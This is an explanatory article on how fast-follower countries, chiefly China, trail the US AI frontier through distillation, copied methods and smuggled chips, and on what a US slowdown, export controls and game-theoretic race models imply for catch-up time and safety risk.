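# Fast-Follower National Strategies and the Race to Build Frontier AI

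## What a fast-follower strategy is and why it matters in an AI race

A fast follower is a firm or country that waits for others to show that a new technique works, then quickly reproduces it and scales it up. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term usually refers to countries. The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given date, released or not. The leader is the country whose laboratories set the frontier, at present the United States. A fast follower's laboratories mainly rebuild what the leader's laboratories have just shown to be possible. China is the main example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. South Korea, Japan, the Gulf states, India and Europe face similar choices about whether to pursue this strategy.

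The strategy matters because it makes the follower's speed depend partly on the leader's. If the leader slows down, the follower may slow down too. This weakens an assumption people often make about an AI race, that each country moves at its own pace and whichever slows down loses. People disagree about how much it weakens that assumption.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the Chinese version as a plan with three steps. China works to match American chip production, which it expects to take about ten years. Meanwhile, it accepts somewhat weaker models, using smuggled chips and stolen techniques to keep the lag to one or two years instead of four or five. It also puts those models into factories, robots and weapons faster than the United States does. In this account, China gives up first place in models because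 it thinks being second does it little harm. The essay relies mostly on private conversations, so it is an outsider's reconstruction of Chinese thinking.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American policy to ideas that spread among officials after the release of ChatGPT: human-level AI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would dominate for good. If all of that is true, arriving seven months late could be as bad as never arriving. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the last idea, which it calls the "durable lead assumption", and argues that AI advantages fade quickly. Its evidence includes a 280-fold fall in the cost of running models between late 2022 and late 2024. That figure shows how cheap a given level of ability becomes, but not what a leader could do during the months when it alone has that level. Bauschard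 (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last, questions that both camps tend to skip.

### Followers, pioneers and adopters

A pioneer pays for experiments whose results nobody knows yet, including the many that fail, while a fast follower skips most of the failures. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that three advances came from Google or OpenAI: the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), scaling laws (which predict how much a model gains from more computing power) and reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering).

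An adopter buys or downloads frontier models and puts them to work, rather than trying to build its own. Much of China's national policy resembles an adopter's. In a working paper summarised by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen call the Chinese strategy "diffusion-forward", meaning that it treats AI as an input into production. Here, "diffusion" is used as it is in the study of races, meaning the part of a follower's progress that comes from the leader's knowledge, products or models. The rest is the follower's own research, which would continue if the leader disappeared.

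Some laboratories look like followers only because they lack chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, devised a way to cut the memory that a running model needs and a cheaper method of training by trial and error. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* credits another, Moonshot AI, with building low-precision arithmetic into training itself, so that the finished model runs on less hardware. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that scarce compute still constrains Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups. So China has adopters in its ministries, and its laboratories include both followers and would-be pioneers. One way to tell a would-be pioneer from a pure follower is to ask whether, if the leader stopped, the laboratory would still have ideas of its own to try once it had caught up and had nothing left to copy.

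### What a follower can copy and what it must own

A frontier model needs compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run it), data, algorithms and people who know how to combine them.

Algorithms are the easiest to copy. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months, sometimes using a fraction of the training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, seven months after its release and with little public information. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once somebody has done it, others know that the effort is worthwhile.

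Copying a rival's methods still takes time and skill. A laboratory that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep advancing in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if borrowed methods worked on the first attempt. Economists use the term absorptive capacity for the skills and organisation a follower needs to use knowledge made elsewhere. Talent matters for that reason. Researchers can bring know-how with them when they change employers or return from abroad, and a country with too few researchers cannot do much with a rival's published paper.

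Developers once had to gather their own training data, but a follower can now get it through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The follower sends the leader's model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have drawn 100 billion from Anthropic's model, Claude. Distilled models can perform worse than the original. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, while a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distillation also requires access to the leader's model, so a leader can prevent followers from distilling its best system by keeping it in-house.

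The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, run, study or retrain it. Nobody can recall the model afterwards. Many Chinese laboratories release their models this way, so American developers can copy good ideas from them in turn.

Any number of laboratories can use the same algorithm at once, but a chip busy with one training run cannot do another, so a follower has to make, buy, rent or smuggle its own chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI guesses, though it calls the guess weak, that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute but not a tenfold one. It adds that a laboratory short of compute has a chance of overtaking only through faster invention, not through replication or distillation.

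This explains the design of export controls, which legally limit sales of chips, chipmaking equipment or computing services abroad. A government is unlikely to keep an idea from spreading abroad once a product has revealed it, but it can stop some shipments of hardware, though not all. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, the best-known Chinese models ran mainly on chips stockpiled before the controls and chips smuggled through third countries.

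### Gap, lag and catch-up time

The question "How far behind is China?" can have three different answers. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the leader's and the follower's best systems on a given date. The lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) separates these quantities in an economic model of AI development.

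Suppose the leader scores 100 on some index of ability and the follower scores 88, and both gain 2 points a month. The gap is 12 points and the lag is six months. Then the leader stops improving. If the follower's 2 points a month came entirely from its own research, it would catch up in six months, the same as the lag. But if only 0.4 points came from its own research and 1.6 from diffusion, its progress would slow, because diffusion weakens in proportion as the gap closes and less remains to copy. By the time the gap is 6 points, the follower would gain only 1.2 points a month. Six months after the halt it would still be more than 3 points behind, and it would take about a year to catch up.

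Gan's own illustration uses nearly the same numbers. In it, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. The six- and 12-month figures are judgments Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 81% is calculated from them in the model rather than measured.

A follower can also stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, a leader seven months ahead can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as the follower can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same seven-month lead would make them about 11 times as long.

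### The dispute in two sentences

One side of the debate holds that a leader that slows down will be overtaken. The title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sums up this view. Some people who want to slow down share the concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues for a slower pace but still insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

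A follower that copies the leader will slow down if the leader does. The newsletter essay *America First* reasons that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American models might be enough to slow the whole world without a treaty. The essay describes this as speculation, and its evidence is mostly a handful of social media posts.

Both sentences can be false, even though they sound like opposites. If the leader in the example above slows from 2 points a month to 1 instead of stopping, the follower never overtakes it, because the follower's own research adds only 0.4 points a month. But the follower does not slow to the leader's new pace, at least at first, so the gap shrinks from 12 points towards 4.5.

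How much a fast follower would slow down if the leader did depends heavily on how much research the follower does itself. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, say we should estimate how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide the sources of Chinese capability into homegrown ones (domestic compute, talent and data) and ones derived from the United States: smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and returning researchers, and the use of American models to speed up work. The American-derived sources would not all stop helping at once. Distillation from a model that has stopped improving yields only limited gains, but smuggled chips keep working and returning researchers remember what they learned.

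The effects of a slowdown also depend on whether companies slow their public releases or their internal development. *America First* suggests that American companies could preserve their lead by holding back public releases while continuing their internal work. This would deprive followers of new models to distill, but it would do little about the dangers of the unreleased systems.

### Three questions and the evidence for them

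A close follower might push the leader to hurry and cut corners. It might also make pioneering less rewarding, since a rival soon gets the same result for less money.

Export controls often keep chips from a fast follower, but they don't stop it from copying ideas. They should therefore mainly slow the follower's own research, which determines whether it overtakes a slower leader. However, the controls may also push the follower to build a chip industry sooner than it otherwise would have.

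A leader can also exercise caution unilaterally, by slowing down or adding safeguards without a matching promise from rivals. Some of these measures are cheap. The Astral Codex Ten essay estimates that the safety tests in recent American bills would cost a company about $25 million, against $25 billion or more to train a next-generation model. People in the laboratories estimate that the full burden, including delays, is closer to 1% of training costs. A tenfold advantage in compute would shrink to about 9.8-fold, which could hardly decide a race whichever side of the dispute is right. Pacing, which means deliberately advancing capabilities more slowly than one could, is far more burdensome, and its advocates disagree about how much is needed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's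 "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small takes many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

Theory can show which conditions would make each answer true. Gan's model gives a speed below which a leader loses its lead, and shows how reducing the follower's own research, as chip controls aim to do, gives the leader more time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rivals who have agreed to go slowly, and finds that a longer delay between building a capability and revealing it makes cheating more attractive, because the cheat gets further ahead before anyone can respond. Neither result establishes how large these quantities are in practice.

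Finished cases in semiconductors and telecoms show whether followers ever took the lead, what trade restrictions did over decades, and how pioneers behaved with a rival close behind. They are less useful for studying caution, because few of those pioneers had reason to fear their own product and no earlier technology contributed as much as AI does to developing its successor.

Researchers can measure the follower's lag and the stocks of chips, and so test whether the gap widens when controls are in place. But nearly all the data come from years when the leader was moving at full speed, and the dispute is about what happens when it isn't. The most direct evidence on that question is how companies and governments behaved in 2026, when some leading laboratories began to hold back, but that evidence covers only a few months.

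## How quickly an imitator catches up: the economics and a worked model

An imitator usually saves time and money, but less than one might expect. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* compares the cost of inventing and imitating 48 new products in the American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, an imitation cost about 65% as much as the original and took about 70% as long to bring to market. For the 14 products that had not yet been imitated, the inventing firm estimated these figures. The costs run from applied research to building a factory, which an imitator needs too. The savings varied widely. For about half the products, the imitator's cost was either below 40% or above 90% of the inventor's, and for about one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as invention. In those cases, the inventor often had know-how from years of making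 similar products, which rivals could not learn from a patent.

Patents gave limited protection. They added a median of 11% to the cost of imitation, and rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. A patent would have made two of the unpatented products cheaper to copy, because it would have required the firm to disclose what it was keeping secret.

### When borrowing works for a country and when it stalls

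The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron applied similar reasoning to whole countries in a 1952 essay. He argued that backwardness had advantages because nineteenth-century Germany and Russia could install the newest machinery at once, without paying for the generations of machines that had led up to it. The further behind a country was, the more technology it could borrow and the faster it could in principle grow. But he thought that banks in Germany and the state in Russia had to supply the capital and direction that private entrepreneurs had supplied in Britain.

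A latecomer also has to understand what it borrows. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's ability to judge and use outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows about the subject, including basic skills, a shared vocabulary and the latest results. Firms acquire much of that knowledge by doing research themselves, so a follower that loses the means to do research may also become worse at copying.

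The skills that make a country good at borrowing technology matter less as it nears the frontier. *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2006) models an economy whose firms both adopt foreign technology and invent their own. Choosing highly skilled managers and firms matters more for invention than for adoption. A country far from the frontier can therefore do well by investing heavily through its existing firms, including some mediocre ones, but it has to become more selective as it gets closer. In the model, countries that cannot make this switch never reach the frontier, and some fail to make it because those who benefit from the old policies bribe politicians to keep them.

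Zilibotti's *Growing and Slowing Down Like China* applies the same model to China and argues that the 2008 stimulus appears to have kept growth investment-led for too long. This argument concerns the whole Chinese economy, but a few AI laboratories could escape the trap even if the rest of the economy did not.

The most pessimistic view of imitation comes from the study of weapons. Gilli and Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, compare Imperial Germany, which built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, with present-day China, which struggles to match American fighter jets. They argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that engineers have not written it down and perhaps could not. In an article for War on the Rocks, they quote former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: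 "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

So far AI models have been more like the battleship. Training a large model also takes tacit skill, but a laboratory can ask its copy and the original the same questions, see where the copy falls short and try again. An aircraft maker cannot test a stolen engine design as cheaply. Imitators have lagged by months rather than decades, which suggests that this tacit skill has not been much of a barrier.

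None of these accounts explains how a follower overtakes a leader that is still advancing. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993), by Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon, offers one explanation. In its model, a new technology is at first no better than the old one is in experienced hands. The leader has that experience and pays high wages, so it keeps the old technology. The follower has less experience to lose and pays lower wages, so it adopts the new one, improves with practice and eventually passes the leader. The theory requires a leader that is slow to switch. It does not fit AI well now, because American laboratories have introduced most of the big changes in method themselves, but it might fit later.

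### Cheaper training helps leader and follower together

The cost of training an AI model to a fixed standard falls quickly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips did more calculations per dollar and algorithms needed fewer calculations. Pilz and colleagues write performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into calculations, and f_a converts calculations into performance. Both conversions improve over time.

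This improvement has an access effect, in which a given level of performance becomes cheaper and more developers can reach it, and a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance. Suppose three developers have large, medium and small budgets, and a new ability appears above a certain level of performance. As training gets cheaper, the developer with the large budget gains the ability first, then the medium one, then the small one. Their ranking never changes, and by the time the small one has the ability, the large one is well beyond it.

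The rates of progress that Pilz and colleagues cite allow a rough estimate of the lag. The price performance of chips doubles about every two years, and the compute that image-recognition algorithms need halves every nine months. Together, these make a given level of performance about 3.6 times cheaper to reach each year. If budgets stayed constant, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's money would reach each level about 22 months after the rival. Chinese laboratories have followed much more closely than that. Rising budgets shorten the lag because a follower whose budget is growing sooner matches what the leader spent earlier. Anything the follower takes from the leader beyond methods that everyone shares also shortens it.

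Concentrated spending and secrecy widen the leader's advantage. AI companies raised their investment thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the largest spenders accounted for most of the increase. Leading laboratories also became more secretive. OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. The advantage shrinks if the leader releases its models' parameters or if performance reaches a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer buys a noticeably better digit reader, and smaller developers have time to catch up.

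A leader that pauses stops using its larger budget to move ahead, while training keeps getting cheaper for the follower. But some of the methods that make training cheaper come from the leader's research, so how long the leader stays ahead depends on how much its pause also slows the follower.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan puts this into a short equation. The follower's own research adds an amount of capability *a* each month. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the capability gap G each month. The follower's speed is therefore

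a + δG.

Only the second term depends on the leader, and it shrinks to nothing as the follower draws level.

Now let the leader stop when the gap is G₀. From then on the gap shrinks at the follower's speed, so

dG/dt = −(a + δG).

It is easier to follow the quantity G + a/δ, because this decays exponentially at the constant rate δ. It starts at G₀ + a/δ, and the follower has caught up when G is zero and only a/δ remains. The starting value is 1 + δG₀/a times the final value. Write u for δG₀/a, which is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Then

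catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

To compare this with the lag, suppose the follower was keeping pace before the halt. It was then covering a + δG₀ a month, so it was G₀/(a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u.

The ratio of catch-up time to lag depends only on u, and it rises as the follower relies more on diffusion. It approaches 1 as u approaches zero, so a follower that copies almost nothing takes about as long to catch up as it was behind. If half the follower's progress comes from diffusion, u is 1 and catching up takes about 1.4 times the lag.

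Gan takes the two inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need "approximately a year" to catch up if the United States halted. With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, the ratio is 2, and solving for u gives about 3.9. Diffusion then contributes about 3.9 times as much to the follower's progress as its own research does, or about 80% of the total.

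It follows that diffusion closes about 13% of the gap each month. The follower's own research alone would take more than 29 months to cover the original gap, so even here most of the catching up happens by copying. The earlier example, with the leader at 100 points and the follower at 88, used these proportions.

### How far a leader can slow down

A leader that slows to a steady speed ν adds ν to the gap each month while the follower takes away a + δG. The gap moves towards the level at which these balance,

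(ν − a)/δ.

If ν is at least as large as *a*, this level is zero or above and the follower never overtakes. If ν is smaller, the follower will pass the leader if both keep going long enough.

In the worked example, *a* is a fifth of the speed at which both countries were moving, so the leader can drop to 20% of its old speed and stay in front indefinitely. In general, the leader can give up the same share of its speed as the follower gets from diffusion. A leader that slows to a tenth of its old speed, below this threshold, loses its lead after about 16 months, only four months later than if it had stopped.

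A leader that slows down can stay ahead and still lose most of the time it could later pause before the follower catches up. If a long period at half speed has reduced the gap to about 4.5 points, the follower would need less than seven months to catch up after a full halt. A country that plans to slow down now and stop later, when the systems are more dangerous, therefore shortens the pause it can take without losing its lead.

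Gan also calculates how much compute the leader would need to keep using for capability research to stay ahead. In this fuller version of the model, research capacity is the square root of research compute, so four times the compute gives only twice the speed. A leader that normally puts half its compute into capability research could cut that share to about 0.86% and keep its lead. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes after about 20 months. The threshold is low because any lead counts, however small. At 0.85%, the follower catches up just as the leader finishes, leaving the leader no time to respond to anything. At 5%, the catch-up time never falls below 4.5 months.

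### Chips or knowledge

A government that wants more time can try to slow the follower's own research (*a*), for instance by withholding chips, or reduce diffusion (δ), for instance by protecting its laboratories' secrets. By Gan's simple formula, halving either one on the day of the halt raises the catch-up time in the worked example from 12 months to about 16. Halving both raises it to 24, because the follower then progresses at half speed. In the fuller model, with growing compute, halving diffusion gives 14.9 months.

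The two halvings differ in difficulty. Research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so a government would have to cut the follower's research compute to a quarter to halve *a*. Gan does not estimate what it would take to halve δ.

For small cuts, the formulas imply that reducing the follower's own research by 1% adds about 1% of the lag to the catch-up time, while reducing diffusion by 1% adds about 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. The two effects are equal if the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12. If the catch-up time is still 12 months but the lag is eight, cutting own research adds twice as much time as cutting diffusion. If the lag is four months, it adds half as much. Which policy works better per percentage point therefore depends on how much the follower copies, and nobody has measured that well.

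Controls imposed years before a halt also have time to change the gap between the leader and the follower. The table shows the result in months, assuming the leader keeps its old speed until the gap stabilizes at a new size.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time if the change comes on the day of the halt | Lag once an earlier change has settled | Catch-up time if the leader halts then |
|---|---|---|---|
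| None | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Own research halved | 16 | 6.8 | 17 |
| Diffusion rate halved | 16 | 12 | 24 |
| Both halved | 24 | 13.5 | 34 |

Halving the follower's own research barely changes its lag. As the follower falls further behind, it has more to copy, and the extra copying makes up most of the loss. Its catch-up time, however, rises by five months. If chip controls work by reducing the follower's own research, the lag is a poor measure of their effect, and a Chinese lag that stays near seven months does not show whether the controls have worked.

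The table treats *a* and δ as independent, but they may not be, because reproducing a rival's method takes absorptive capacity, including skilled researchers and spare chips. If a shortage of chips slows copying as well as invention, the last row may describe strict chip controls better than the second, and the lag would grow visibly.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The 80% figure is based on a one-year estimate that the AI Futures Project does not derive. The project explains that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, and then gives the number. Citing the 80% as evidence that China depends on American progress would be circular, because the estimate was based on a belief in that dependence.

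The result is also sensitive to the lag and the catch-up time. With a catch-up time of 12 months, a lag of four months implies that 94% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and a lag of eight months implies 58%. Epoch AI supports the middle of this range. Its average lag of seven months, with individual gaps from four to 14, would put the diffusion share at about 70%. The estimated catch-up time matters just as much. If it were really nine months and the lag six, the share would again be 58%, and the leader would have to maintain 42% of its old speed, instead of 20%, to hold its lead.

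Gan's own calibration allows a partial check. In it, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability, which under the square-root rule corresponds to only 1.7% of the leader's compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, used equally well, would reach about 32%. With the six-month lag unchanged, Gan reports catch-up times of 9.1 months for a follower at 27% and 7.6 months for one at 42%. A follower with a tenth of the compute would therefore need between 7.6 and 9.1 months, not 12, unless it used its chips much less productively or spent most of them on copying. A follower with as much compute as the leader and no diffusion would need only 4.4 months.

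The follower might also do more of its own research once there is less to copy. The simple formula keeps *a* at its value before the halt, but researchers who had been reproducing American methods would presumably move to other work. If the follower doubled its own research on the day the leader stopped, and diffusion continued as before, it would catch up in about eight months. Acemoglu and colleagues give a reason to think the shift to original research would be difficult, since an organisation good at adopting may not be good at inventing, though some Chinese laboratories already do original work.

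Diffusion may be less smooth than the equation implies. A thief who copies a model's parameters closes the whole gap to that model overnight. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so China could obtain superhuman systems soon after the United States builds them. It suggests that a leader that slowed down to improve its security might end up further ahead at the levels that matter most. In Gan's terms, such a leader would accept a smaller gap for a while in return for a lower δ. Catching up could also take longer than the formula implies. If the last part of a leader's advantage is tacit, as Gilli and Gilli find with fighter jets, diffusion could slow more than proportionally as the gap shrinks.

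The fuller version models a future period rather than 2026. The period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. During that period AI speeds up research in both countries, by a factor of ten between the first milestone and the last. Gan calls the inputs illustrative and the results scenarios. In the model, both countries also move along a single scale of capability, so a follower cannot leapfrog by finding a different route.

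The growth of compute complicates a pause even if every other input is right. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. If both countries agree to stop and the follower secretly restarts at once, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. After a year of honest pausing it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have many more chips, although the capability gap would not have changed. Gan then bases a game about international agreements on this shrinking interval. When the leader pauses alone, the original 12 months already includes the follower's growth in compute. The leader's stock of chips also grows during the pause, so it can resume at a higher speed than before.

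## Who takes risks in a race: game models and an experiment

Gan's catch-up formulas treat each country's speed as fixed. In a race, each side chooses how fast to move and how careful to be, and its best choice depends on what it expects from the other. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. In the models that include hostility between the players, hostility makes a race more dangerous, but results differ on whether the world is safer with a follower close behind the leader or far behind it.

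### Why a small lead makes the leader careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest race model. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds, and if the project fails, it causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Here e is the enmity between the teams, ranging from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

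Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore challenges the leader only if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses Δ/e, the highest level of safety that still keeps the follower out, or full safety if the lead is larger than e.

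With maximum enmity, a lead of 0.3 produces a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces that chance to 40%. A larger lead makes the leader more careful and leaves the follower less able to threaten it. Because the follower always loses, its own safety level doesn't matter, and it raises the risk only by being close to the leader.

The result depends on how much the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know everything. A team that sees a rival just behind it knows that giving up a little safety will decide the race, while a team that knows nothing has much less reason to think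 so. When capability and enmity both matter less, full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge.

### Luck and secrecy

In that model, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add chance and a quantity called decisiveness, which measures how much a given advantage improves a state's chance of winning. A state that is ahead by 0.5, after subtracting its safety effort, wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and over 99% of the time if it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states have more reason to give up safety for an advantage when it improves their odds more.

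As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader behaves as Armstrong and colleagues found. The follower also becomes more careful as the gap widens, but only up to a point. If enmity is 0.9 and the gap is large, the leader chooses full safety and the follower chooses a safety level of 0.1. The follower's recklessness is harmless in that case because it has no chance of winning, but it adds to the risk once luck gives the follower a chance.

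Luck also affects whether open information makes a race more dangerous. States that learn each other's capabilities may cut corners if they are close, or take fewer risks if they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information is more dangerous than secrecy only in very decisive races, where luck matters little (above a decisiveness of about 6 in the case they plot). When each state knows only its own capability, weaker states take more risk because they expect to be behind.

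Their historical example is the American missile programme of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. This is good evidence that a country can race against a lead that does not exist, but weaker evidence about safety, because the United States responded by building more missiles, which need not mean building them carelessly.

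Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then gets less benefit from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. Both states choose half as much safety as when only the winner can cause a disaster, if the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, enmity is at its maximum, and neither state knows its capability. This version describes a fast follower that keeps training its own systems after the leader has succeeded.

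### When a follower gambles

States can also wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models that choice. A state's knowledge has three levels. At the top level, it has mastered the technology and can win without risk. At either lower level, it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. A state at the middle level can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better, with less risk of disaster. A state gets 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is enmity, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. Because e is always below 1, both prefer losing to a disaster.

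When the leader is at the middle level and the follower is at the bottom, the follower has only a crude version of the technology, which it barely understands. If that version is unlikely to work, or if losing would not be so bad, the follower waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. But if the follower dreads losing and its crude version has a fair chance of working, it deploys before the leader can master the technology, which may push the leader into taking more risk as well. The danger then falls if the follower catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace. Runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and those with no hope of winning give up, but a runner slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner.

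In the same model, safety research can make a disaster more likely. In an example with low enmity, if the most powerful version causes a disaster in more than about 20% of attempts, neither state deploys while one is ahead. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy it at once, whatever their positions. Research that lowers the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% therefore raises the overall chance of a disaster. Further improvements reduce it.

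### Why the models disagree about distance

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower is most dangerous when it is level with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues get the same result in a simulation where both states know each other's capabilities. Their result holds even though a weaker state can win by luck, so a follower's chance of winning from behind cannot be the whole reason Stafford and colleagues reach a different answer.

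The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what catching up does for the follower. In the first two, greater capability improves a team's position in the race but does not make its technology safer. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the knowledge that makes a state stronger also gives it a less dangerous way to compete. States in that model can also act early, so a follower that is about to lose has a reason to do so.

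Which assumption fits AI depends on what followers copy. A laboratory becomes safer as it catches up if it learns to test and control a system while learning to build it, but one that distils the leader's abilities may acquire them without the safeguards. In that case, the warning about close followers applies.

The danger from a distant follower also depends on whether the race ends when the leader finishes. Gan calculates the chance of a catastrophe if the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research. If the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other, the pause lowers the chance from 80% to 29%. If the follower carries on until it finishes too, the pause lowers it only from 99% to 94%. These figures depend on a guess that full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 75% risk.

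Even if whoever finishes first removes the danger, a careful leader can make things worse by slowing down at the wrong time. In the same scenario, a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, so the follower has time to get close with dangerous systems.

### An experiment on falling behind

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) predicts when people will cut corners. In its model, unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but may suffer a setback that wipes out their own gains. Players gradually copy whichever strategy earns more. When the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, everyone would be better off if all played safe once the risk of a setback exceeds 33%, but unsafe play still spreads until the risk exceeds 78%.

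In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a similar game. In each round, a safe move advanced a player 1 step, while an unsafe move advanced them 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The risk of a setback rose with a player's share of unsafe moves, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who always played unsafe. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback.

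The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. The first result does not fit well with the theory of Han and colleagues, in which unsafe play spreads at 60% and dies out at 90%, although the two games have different payoffs.

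Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward. The clearest was that the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe (fullest regression, p = 0.002). People who started with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). For players who had just played unsafe, the estimated effect reverses, and those ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again. The researchers chose these analyses after their planned tests had failed,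 so a new experiment is needed to confirm the patterns.

Another possible explanation, besides fear, is the game's rules. Losers could not suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payment for unsafe moves at little risk. A country losing an AI race could still be harmed by an accident in its own laboratories.

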